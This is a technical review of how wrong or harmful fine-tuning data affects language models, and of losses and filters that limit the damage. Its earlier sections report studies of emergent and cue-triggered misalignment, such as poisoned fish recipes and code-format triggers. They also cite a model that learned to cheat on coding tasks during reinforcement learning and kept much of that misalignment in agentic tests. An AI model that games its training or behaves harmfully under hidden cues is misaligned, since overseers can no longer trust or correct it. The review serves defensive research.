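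The threshold is 25% with $a = 8$ and $b = 2$, and 75% with the values swapped. Code would then have a higher threshold than health advice if insecure code is weaker evidence of bad character than harmful health advice, which is plausible because well-meaning programmers often write insecure code. But fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of code to how the dataset was produced.

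Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find a general threshold, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. They contradict themselves about the result: they report in the abstract that 10–25% wrong data dramatically lowers performance on the task but not moral alignment, call the effect on both insignificant in the results section, and describe a dramatic drop in both at 10% in the conclusion. Their figures mostly support the results section. In the table, the harmful answers are replies to questions unrelated to the training topic, and paired figures are for obviously wrong and subtly wrong training answers.

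| Wrong training answers | Poor or dangerous code | Harmful answers after finance training | Harmful answers after legal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% / 38.9% | 29.7% / 46.5% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning wrote poor or dangerous code 4% of the time, so training with 10% wrong data did no measurable harm to its code. Ouyang and colleagues use this untuned model as their "100% correct" point, so they can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. In finance, the number of answers rated excellent fell from 89 to 16 out of 100 after training with 10% obviously wrong data, but the number rated good rose from 8 to 83, and none were poor or dangerous. The model may have copied the plainer style of the training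 answers. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers would have shown whether the wrong data caused the drop.

The appendix contains further errors. The alignment figures for health are an exact copy of those for finance, and some alignment scores are 0 where every answer was good or excellent. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and has an interest in the conclusion that data needs very careful checking.

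The share of wrong answers in the training data may be the wrong thing to measure. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, had roughly the same effect. Some examples mattered far more than others, and the most influential ones differed between models. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was used.

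The effect of errors also depends on what the rest of the data contains. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of its answers were misaligned. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered its share of the data from 50% to 33%, but the misalignment rate fell only to 26.3%. When Epifano instead replaced that half with correct medical answers, the share of bad advice fell to 25% and the misalignment rate to 14.1%. A threshold found with one mixture therefore can't be assumed to hold for another with the same percentage of errors.

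### Retraining on correct data

Emergent misalignment often seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues further trained their GPT-4o model, which they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs, on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so it had apparently lost more of the broad behaviour than of the original habit. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

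*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that three open models showed little misalignment after most combinations of bad data followed by correct data. How quickly models recover is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

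However, length can't be the whole explanation. Epifano compared further training on corrected medical answers with further training on general chat, using the same number of answer tokens for each. The corrected answers lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 points more. Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to those in the bad dataset, so a developer may not need to find every faulty example to repair a model trained on them.

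### Misalignment that needs a cue

All these results come from tests with general questions. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass such tests and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were normal. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its replies to a user who was bored on a road trip were harmless, but 8.7% of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" gave 4.3%, compared with zero for the ordinary version of the question. A third question, about a seafood dinner party, gave 1.4%. These three questions were selected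 from eight pairs, so they don't give an average rate. But boredom and money have nothing to do with recipes, so the model hadn't just learned to poison fish dishes.

The second experiment produced a much stronger effect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and asked the standard questions both normally and with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the instruction raised the share of misaligned answers to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

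This is the clearest case of brittleness from diluted bad data, because a change of format that should be irrelevant turns safe answers into harmful ones. Dilution also had little effect under the template, where reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%. This may be because $\eta_c$, in the formula for topics, is 100% for coding prompts in every mixture. Chat examples lower the overall share of bad answers, but every coding prompt in the data still has an insecure answer.

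Correct data can therefore counteract an error only if it covers the context in which the error occurs. Epifano's results fit this, since correct medical answers helped far more than a larger proportion of general chat. Even then, the evidence is incomplete. Wang and colleagues mixed secure with insecure code, which lowers the share of bad answers to coding prompts, but their main test used general questions without a coding template.

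Training on correct data after the bad data worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 chat examples. Under the Python template, 0.41% of its answers were then misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions. That is far below 22.3%, but above the zero they measured before any fine-tuning. They also cite a more realistic case at Anthropic, where a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Later safety training removed its misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

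A developer can test for conditional misalignment with prompts that resemble the bad data, but the right cue is hard to guess without knowing which data was bad. Individual questions are also unreliable tests. On some, the misalignment rate under the template peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, and repeated training runs confirmed that this wasn't chance.

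### Deliberately bad data and honest mistakes

Nearly all the bad answers in these experiments came from models that researchers had told to be wrong or harmful, and the answers share a style and often an apparent purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on such uniform data shifts a model's internal activity even on unrelated text. In tests on 33 models, an automated investigator used these shifts to identify the general aim of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the uniform data mostly removed it. Experiments that train a model only on bad advice therefore probably overstate the effect of a few bad answers in a varied dataset.

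The apparent intention behind an answer also seems to matter. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that users asked for it, for example to teach a security class. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues later found a conditional effect in GPT-4.1, which gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the prompt had a similar educational framing, but GPT-4o gave hardly any. If a good reason for the bad code makes this much difference, an honest mistake may also do less harm than a deliberate one.

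*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It describes a system that predicts, before training, whether a dataset will make a model misaligned. A language model reads part of the dataset and rates how coherent and deliberate its flaws are, as opposed to scattered noise. The system relies heavily on this rating. Given one case that led to misalignment and one that didn't, it rates the first as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test included real training collections with 10–50% bad examples added. But Chen and colleagues wrote those examples to produce particular faults, so the test didn't measure the effect of honest mistakes either.

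Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written datasets. Broad misalignment appeared only when the resulting model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These datasets weren't collections of mistakes, so the result doesn't rule out harm from a large set of consistent human errors.

Deliberately bad data is a reasonable substitute for honest mistakes in tests of whether a model will learn an error as a rule for one topic or format. Tülu 3 learned such rules from unintentionally bad data, and the text-to-SQL model trained on uncorrected BIRD records rarely used DISTINCT where it should have. If annotators all follow an outdated dosage guideline, a model will probably learn the outdated doses. Expecting the same model to recommend crime is a much larger inference. To test whether it would, researchers could fine-tune one model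 on real, repeated annotator mistakes and another on corrected answers to the same prompts, then question both with and without cues from the affected topic.

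## Loss functions that give doubtful tokens less weight

Cross-entropy loss produces the largest gradients on target tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and many errors are among them. A developer who can't find the errors can switch to a loss that gives such tokens less weight. This can raise accuracy a lot when the model already knows the subject, but it also keeps the model from learning much from correct tokens that it rates as unlikely. Most of the reported gains come from experiments on ordinary training data, so they are weak evidence that these losses protect against errors.

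### How hard each loss pulls on a token

A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, a small rise in its score raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. A loss $f(p)$ therefore pulls the score up with strength

$$W(p) = -f'(p)\,p(1-p)$$

For cross-entropy, $f(p) = -\log p$ and the pull is $1-p$. A simpler loss, $-p$, rewards the model directly for the probability it gives to the target, and its pull is $p(1-p)$. Both belong to one family:

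$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad W_\alpha(p) = p^\alpha(1-p)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which trains a model exactly as $-p$ does, because the constant 1 doesn't affect the gradient. The gradient with respect to the token's logit is largest at $p = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, so a larger $\alpha$ concentrates training on tokens to which the model already assigns higher probability.

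| Probability of the target | Cross-entropy | α = 0.5 | −p | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Cross-entropy and $-p$ give nearly the same gradient for a token with probability 0.9, but at a probability of 0.01 the cross-entropy gradient is 100 times as large. In the earlier example of a long reasoning trace with ten wrong tokens, those tokens contribute about 7% of the total gradient under cross-entropy but less than 0.1% under $-p$.

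Correct tokens to which the model gives a low probability lose just as much weight as wrong ones. If training moves only the target's score, in small steps at the same learning rate, raising its probability from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as long with $-p$ as with cross-entropy, and raising it from 0.01% takes almost 1,000 times as long. A company's product codes may well start that low, so a model fine-tuned with $-p$ might never learn them.

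### Older remedies from image classification

Researchers first used such losses on mislabelled images. One is the mean absolute error, which adds up the gaps between the model's probabilities and a target of 1 for the given label and 0 for every other label. The gap on the given label is $1-p$, and the gaps on the others also add up to $1-p$, so the total is $2(1-p)$, which is the loss $-p$ apart from constants.

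It tolerates uniform noise because the values of $1-p_k$ over all $K$ labels always add up to $K-1$. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, the average loss on noisy labels is

$$(1-\eta)(1-p) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{\text{wrong } k}(1-p_k) = \eta + \left(1-\frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right)(1-p)$$

Toner and Storkey's formula for choosing a checkpoint with noisy validation data has the same form. If the noise rate is below the usual limit of $(K-1)/K$, any change that lowers the noisy loss also lowers the clean loss. With two labels and 40% noise, the ideal model under cross-entropy gives the right label a probability of 60%, while the ideal model under $-p$ gives it 100%. The $-p$ loss also weakens the training signal to memorise wrong labels. Once a model gives the right label a probability of 99%, a mislabelled copy of the example produces a gradient of size 0.0099 on the wrong label's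 logit, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

The same property makes consistent errors worse. If 60% of the answers on a topic contain the same mistake, the ideal model under cross-entropy makes that mistake 60% of the time, while the ideal model under $-p$ always makes it. When a question has several good answers, the ideal model under $-p$ also gives only the most common one.

Training with mean absolute error can also be very slow, for the reason given above. In 2018 researchers therefore proposed the family $f_\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as a compromise and called it generalised cross-entropy.

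Another remedy uses a matrix of error probabilities. Let $T_{jk}$ be the probability that annotators write label $k$ when the true label is $j$. For an observed label $k$, the corrected loss is

$$-\log \sum_{j} T_{jk}\,p_j$$

The model predicts the true label, and the matrix converts that prediction into probabilities for the label an annotator would give. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of positive reviews as negative. If the model assigns probability 1 to "positive" but the review is labelled "negative", the loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would be infinite. Making the model less confident to allow for annotators' mistakes therefore no longer reduces the loss.

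A developer can estimate the matrix for a short list of labels from a few hundred checked examples, but nobody can write it down for free text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 10 billion entries, and even those wouldn't be enough, because the chance that "14" turns into "17" depends on the problem. A matrix over whole answers would be far too large, since there are about $10^{1500}$ possible answers of 300 tokens. Many questions also have several right answers, and if the third line of a solution is wrong, there may be no "true" fourth line to which the matrix could apply. Losses that depend only on $p$ avoid these problems because they don't require a model of the errors.

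### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, first released in October 2025, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested when the older idea helps language models, using 8 models and 27 benchmarks across 7 domains. They arranged tasks by the average probability that a model gives to the training targets before fine-tuning, and called this scale the model-capability continuum. The average was about 0.8 for competition maths, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles in which large letters are drawn with ordinary characters.

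| Task and model | Before | Cross-entropy | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Maths, DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

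The loss $-p$ did clearly better in maths and failed completely on the puzzles. In medicine the averages were close, but the results on individual test sets differed widely. With $-p$, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13 points higher on one set of science questions and 10 points lower on one set of clinical cases.

Keeping cross-entropy but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well as $-p$ in maths, and slightly better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 38.2%. The benefit therefore seems to come from suppressing unlikely tokens, which both methods do. Further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B support this, since most of the damage from cross-entropy came from the least likely tenth of the tokens, and training on only the most likely tenth gave the best results. A model can't learn much new mathematics from tokens it already predicts, so this fine-tuning probably did little more than bring out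 existing ability.

Which loss works better also depends on the size of the model. In general instruction tuning, cross-entropy worked better for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and $-p$ for a 14-billion-parameter one. In maths, the advantage of $-p$ grew between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Cross-entropy worked better on instructions in languages with little pretraining data.

Li, Qiu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, $-p$ reduces errors faster than cross-entropy when the model is strong and more slowly when its predictions are uniform. The proof covers only the first instant of training, so it doesn't show which loss is better by the end.

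They suggest that developers measure the average probability of their targets before choosing a loss. This takes little compute, but it can mislead on noisy data because wrong targets also lower the average. Many errors in a dataset on a familiar subject could make the subject look unfamiliar, and the developer would then choose cross-entropy when $-p$ might help. An average also hides a mix of familiar and unfamiliar material, such as familiar legal reasoning that cites new statutes.

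### The advantage disappears on complex traces

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues, whose student models learned maths from wrong traces, reported that $-p$ can also fail in a familiar subject. They compared it with cross-entropy on three sets of maths solutions. The simple set came from NuminaMath, the collection that Li, Qiu and colleagues used, and averaged 426 tokens per solution. Qwen3-4B wrote the other two, with its long "thinking" mode off for the medium set (1,337 tokens) and on for the complex set (9,062 tokens). Each cell gives average accuracy with cross-entropy, then with $-p$.

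| Model | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark where the teacher backtracks or tries another idea in the complex traces. These words are hard to predict, so $-p$ barely trains on them, and the student doesn't learn when to change course or stop. Answer lengths support this explanation for two of the four models. After training on complex traces with $-p$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 29,200 tokens per answer, compared with 13,800 after cross-entropy, and Llama also wrote much more. But both Qwen3 models wrote less with $-p$ and still lost accuracy, so a failure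 to stop can't fully explain the reversal.

Besides complexity, the three sets differ in their authors and in training length, which was one epoch for the simple set and three for the medium one. Yu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both losses, although $-p$ produces smaller gradients. Tuning the rate for each loss might narrow the gap, though it probably would not close the 29-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B.

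The result may still fit the continuum, because a long trace of trial and error can be unfamiliar to a model that knows the mathematics in it. Comparing the average probability of the tokens in each set would help to check this. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. With cross-entropy, replacing the simple solutions with medium ones raised scores by 16 to 20 points, while switching from cross-entropy to $-p$ on the simple set raised them by 9 to 15.

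Even where $-p$ raised average accuracy, it sometimes reduced the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. After training on the medium set, this share was 69.6% with cross-entropy and 62.5% with $-p$ for the Qwen3-4B base model. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop, but the other two models hardly changed. One would expect a loss that favours the most common answer to reduce variety in this way.

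*Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* (2026) proposes a loss between the two, because the gradient of $-p$ vanishes on unlikely tokens, which severely hinders learning new concepts.

### Choosing tokens with a second model

A loss that depends on $p$ is equivalent to cross-entropy with a weight on each token. Multiplying the cross-entropy pull, $1-p$, by a weight of $p$ gives $p(1-p)$, which is the pull of the loss $-p$. So $-p$ is cross-entropy weighted by the model's confidence, a version called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). Other methods base the weight on more than $p$ alone.

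Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, compare two models. One is the base model, and the other is a reference model, usually the base model after fine-tuning on part of the data. Each answer token gets the score

$$\text{score} = \log p_{\text{reference}} - \log p_{\text{base}}$$

A high score means fine-tuning made the token more likely. The method keeps the highest-scoring 60% of tokens in the whole dataset and sets the loss on the rest to zero. An iterative version splits the data into five parts, trains on the first, and uses the latest model to clean each new part before training on it.

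On seven general benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 49.9% after training on all tokens, 49.4% with a random 60% of tokens, 52.0% with one round of cleaning and 53.0% with the iterative version. Pang and colleagues report a relative gain of 6.3% for this model, which corresponds to 3.1 percentage points. About two-thirds of that gain came from two benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one on questions in several languages. For the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the best iterative scores were 2.5 and 0.9 points higher than the scores from training on all tokens.

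Pang and colleagues give a bound that shows when dropping tokens should pay. With $M$ training tokens, a share $\eta_{\text{tok}}$ of which are wrongly kept or wrongly dropped, the error is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no more than

$$\eta_{\text{tok}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

Cleaning lowers the bound's first term but raises the second, because fewer tokens remain. With 10 million tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, keeping 60% of them raises the second term by only 0.03 percentage points, so even slightly accurate cleaning improves the bound. But a better bound doesn't guarantee a better model, and the proof treats tokens as independent even though words in a sentence depend on each other.

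The choice of reference model strongly affects the results. When Pang and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned reference with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score on the multilingual questions fell from 52.6% to 39.2%. The larger model itself scored only 21.6% on that test. In the iterative version, scores on MMLU fell slightly with each round, while scores on the misconceptions test rose. The method seems to reinforce whatever the reference model has already learned.

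This suggests that token cleaning could remove random errors but would keep consistent ones. A random wrong number should score low, because training on other examples doesn't make it more likely, but the reference model has already learned a consistent error from the first part of the data, so that error should score high. Pang and colleagues didn't test either case. By "noise" they mean uninformative tokens, and they had already used quality ratings to select their 50,000 examples from a pool of 300,000.

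### Probability and entropy together

A token can be unlikely because many others would fit or because the model strongly favours a different one. In a solution, "essentially" can have a low probability because "basically" and other words would do as well, while "17" can have one because the model gives almost all the probability to "14". Entropy separates the two cases, since it is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it favours one.

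Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, combine probability and entropy in a method called RankTuner. It ranks all tokens by probability and compares the target's rank with the rank expected if the model picked a token itself. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rank is $1(0.5) + 2(0.3) + 3(0.2) = 1.7$. A target that ranks much lower than expected gets a larger weight. In practice, RankTuner uses the approximation

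$$S = (p\,s)^{-K}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{[\log_2(\max(R, s)+1)]^2}$$

where $R$ is the target's rank and $s$ estimates the expected rank from the entropy $H$ in bits. It equals $2^H/4 + 1$ when $H$ is at least 2, and otherwise 2 minus the highest probability. For maths, the final weight is $pS$, and for general fine-tuning it is $S$.

The next table applies these formulas to two cases. In the first, the model assigns 98% probability to "14" and 1% to the wrong target "17", with the remaining 1% spread over 18 other numbers. In the second, the target is one of 20 equally likely words. The table also includes Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), which weights each token by its entropy alone.

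| Method | Weight on the wrong number | Weight on the interchangeable word |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |
| DFT, or −p | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| EAFT | 0.05 | 1 |
| RankTuner for maths | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| RankTuner for general data | 6.2 | 1.1 |

EAFT treats the contradiction as a sign that the target is probably bad to learn from, and nearly ignores it. RankTuner treats the contradiction as an important mistake by the model. On general data, RankTuner would give this wrong number six times the weight that cross-entropy does, which is sensible only if the targets are reliable.

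Yu, Wei and colleagues present a noise-insertion test as evidence that RankTuner is less sensitive to noise. They inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about aerobic exercise, into the middle of 100 of 1,000 maths solutions, and ranked all answer tokens by each of three measures of importance. The top tenth contained 55% of the inserted tokens when ranked by entropy, 40% when ranked by low probability and 26% when ranked by RankTuner's measure, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth.

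The test gives little evidence about training on wrong answers, because Yu, Wei and colleagues scored the tokens but trained no model on the altered solutions. The comparison also treats unlikely tokens as important, as cross-entropy does, whereas DFT would give them hardly any weight. Finally, RankTuner's measure is highest for a wrong number in an otherwise normal solution, which is a different kind of error from a stray sentence about exercise.

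Their accuracy results come from fine-tuning on 10,000 unaltered NuminaMath solutions. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.1% on the five maths tests before fine-tuning, 25.1% after cross-entropy, 38.6% after DFT and 40.7% after RankTuner. Cross-entropy lowered the model's score by 8 points, which accounts for more than half of DFT's 13.5-point lead over it. RankTuner has a clearer advantage over DFT in variety, solving 66% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 57% for DFT.

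### Shrinking an update and reversing it

All these methods share a limit, which Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, pointed out in September 2026. With a weight $w$ on a target token $y$, a training step changes the scores in the direction

$$w\,(e_y - \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the list of the model's probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. If $w$ is positive, the step raises the target's score and lowers the others. If $w$ is zero, nothing happens. A wrong answer with a weight of 0.01 still pushes the model towards the wrong answer, only more gently.

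Li, He and colleagues note that this applies only to one token's part of the loss. A weighted loss could still correct an error, because all training examples update the same model parameters and correct answers in other examples can counteract it. If every example on a topic contains the same error, however, few other examples will counteract it, and a small positive weight may only delay the model from learning it.

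Their own method, SCALE, makes its correction after training. It first trains a LoRA adapter with ordinary cross-entropy and freezes it, then learns a multiplier $\lambda$ for the adapter's output at each token and layer component:

$$Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

Here $h$ is the input to the component, $W$ is the original weights and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change. A multiplier of 1 keeps the change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Training adjusts the multipliers only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions and does not use the correct answers.

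Lower entropy helps when the model already favours the right answer. Li, He and colleagues use a two-answer example to show that it hurts when the model favours the wrong one. SCALE could therefore make a model more certain of a consistent error that it has learned well.

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | DFT | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | 37.5 | 43.6 |
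| Qwen3-4B base | 20.0 | 34.7 | 36.6 |

These averages on maths benchmarks overstate SCALE's performance, because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and reported the range that scored best on those same benchmarks. This selection could account for much of the 1.9-point lead on Qwen3-4B, though less easily for the 6-point lead on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Their programming results also weaken the case for DFT. It scored 40.0% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.7% for ordinary LoRA, and did slightly worse than LoRA on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li, Qiu and colleagues had found that $-p$ beat cross-entropy on code, so whether it helps with code depends on the model or the data.

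### Gains on ordinary data and gains on known errors

The large gains for $-p$ and its relatives come from training on NuminaMath solutions that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Those solutions surely contain some errors, but EAFT's results suggest that errors aren't the reason for the gains. As the table of weights shows, EAFT and DFT both give almost no weight to a target that contradicts a confident model, but only DFT also gives less weight to interchangeable words. In the tests by Yu, Wei and colleagues, DFT beat cross-entropy by 11 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 14 on Qwen3-8B, while EAFT beat it by about 1 point on each. Most of DFT's benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the model's own style. This explanation fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that rewording correct human solutions raised accuracy.

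Yu and colleagues' comparison of correct and wrong traces, run with both losses, comes closest to a test on known errors. Training on wrong traces instead of correct ones lowered average maths accuracy by 1.0 points with cross-entropy and 0.8 points with $-p$. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show that $-p$ protects against errors. It isn't good evidence against $-p$ either, because the wrong traces did so little harm that a more robust loss had little room to improve the result.

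Flipped sentiment labels, which left Qwen2-0.5B worse than it was before fine-tuning, would make a harder test. In theory, $-p$ should do much better than cross-entropy on them, because the model already favoured the right answers. The test should also include a few facts that the model doesn't know, to measure how much $-p$ stops it from learning new knowledge. It should also include a dataset with a consistent error, where $-p$ could well do worse than cross-entropy.

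No function of $p$ can distinguish a wrong token from a new fact when the model assigns both the same low probability. The developer needs outside information to separate them. For example, a record of where annotators tend to make mistakes would let the developer mask the loss on those tokens alone, while checking the example itself might lead the developer to remove it.

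## Finding, removing and rewriting faulty examples

A developer can also look for the faulty examples and delete them or write new answers. Language models have made this inexpensive. It works well on blatant errors in subjects the model has already learned, but much less well on material that is new to the model.

### Signs of a faulty example

The simplest sign of a faulty example is a high loss. Tänzer and colleagues found most of the wrong labels in their named-entity recognition data this way, but correct answers to hard questions also have a high loss. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested how often a high loss means an error, using pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. It flipped the labels on the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, and the model trained on the flipped pairs did no better. Flipping helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong,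 so the test rules out that most of them were wrong, but a large minority still could be.

A confident prediction that contradicts the label is more specific, because it also suggests a possible right answer. The evidence is stronger still when several models agree against a label, although models trained on similar text share some mistakes. Steele's method compares two adapters of different rank on the same base model.

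An annotator's track record is also evidence of whether their labels are correct. If an annotator got half of the checkable items wrong, their other labels are doubtful too, even those that look plausible. But many datasets don't record who wrote each label.

### Confident learning

Many current filters build on *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which combined older ideas into a method for classifiers. The method first splits the data into parts, usually four. A model trains on three of them and predicts the labels of the fourth, and this repeats until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

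The method then sets a threshold for each class $j$, which is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on the examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

An example counts as a likely member of class $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. If it reaches several thresholds, we assign it to the class with the highest probability. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class.

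Suppose a company has 600 messages labelled "billing" and 400 labelled "delivery", with thresholds of 70% and 60% respectively. If the model gives a "billing" message a 65% probability of "delivery", the message counts as a likely error because 65% is above the "delivery" threshold. At 55%, the message counts towards neither label, even though "delivery" is the model's first choice.

| Given label | Likely billing | Likely delivery | Neither |
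|---|---|---|---|
| Billing (600) | 360 | 40 | 200 |
| Delivery (400) | 10 | 240 | 150 |

The 50 messages in the off-diagonal cells are the suspected label errors. To estimate the noise rate, the method leaves out the "neither" column and scales the remaining counts in each row up to the row's full total. This gives an estimate of 60 wrong billing labels and 16 wrong delivery labels, or 7.6% of the data. The developer can delete the 50 suspected errors and give the remaining examples of each class more weight to compensate.

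Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning finds exactly the wrong labels if errors depend only on the true class and the model's mistakes never push a probability across a threshold. Consistent errors on one kind of message break the first condition. If annotators gave almost every message about gift cards the same wrong label, a model trained on three-quarters of the data would predict that label for gift-card messages in the remaining quarter. The method would then flag any gift-card message that someone had labelled correctly as an error.

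The method's value also depends on how noisy the data is. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compared it with deleting the same number of examples at random. The method clearly helped on a noisy set of 2,337 examples about whether one sentence follows from another, but not on a clean set of 49,123. Nobody checked the deleted examples by hand, so it isn't known how many were wrong.

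### RobustFT step by step

Class thresholds don't work for free text because it has no short list of classes. In December 2024, Luo and colleagues proposed RobustFT, in which a language model answers the training questions and compares its answers with the given ones. *Filtering before Tuning* (2026) describes a different method, also called RobustFT, that handles noisy labels for code models.

RobustFT has six steps before the final fine-tuning:

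1. The model answers every training question directly.
2. It answers again with step-by-step reasoning, reviews that reasoning, and repeats the cycle.
3. A checker compares both answers with the given label. Examples on which they agree go into a trusted set, and the rest into a suspect set.
4. For each suspect question, the method retrieves a few of the most similar trusted examples. The model answers a third time with these in its prompt.
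5. A reviewer, also a language model, reads the answers from steps 2 and 4 and writes a new label.
6. The method ranks the new labels by how confident the model was in step 4 and keeps the top half.

The confidence score in the last step is the average of minus the log probability over the $N$ tokens of the answer:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid q, y_{<j})$$

Luo and colleagues call this measure entropy, though it covers only the tokens in the answer, not all the alternatives. The model then trains on the trusted set plus the relabelled examples that remain. In the example in their published code, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models they fine-tune, does the relabelling.

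Suppose a training question asks which organ makes insulin, and its label is "liver". The model answers "pancreas" both times, so the checker marks the example as suspect. The method retrieves trusted questions about other hormones, and with these in the prompt, the model gives "pancreas" a probability of 95%. The reviewer receives two matching answers and outputs "pancreas". For a one-token answer, the score is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, which is probably low enough to keep the example.

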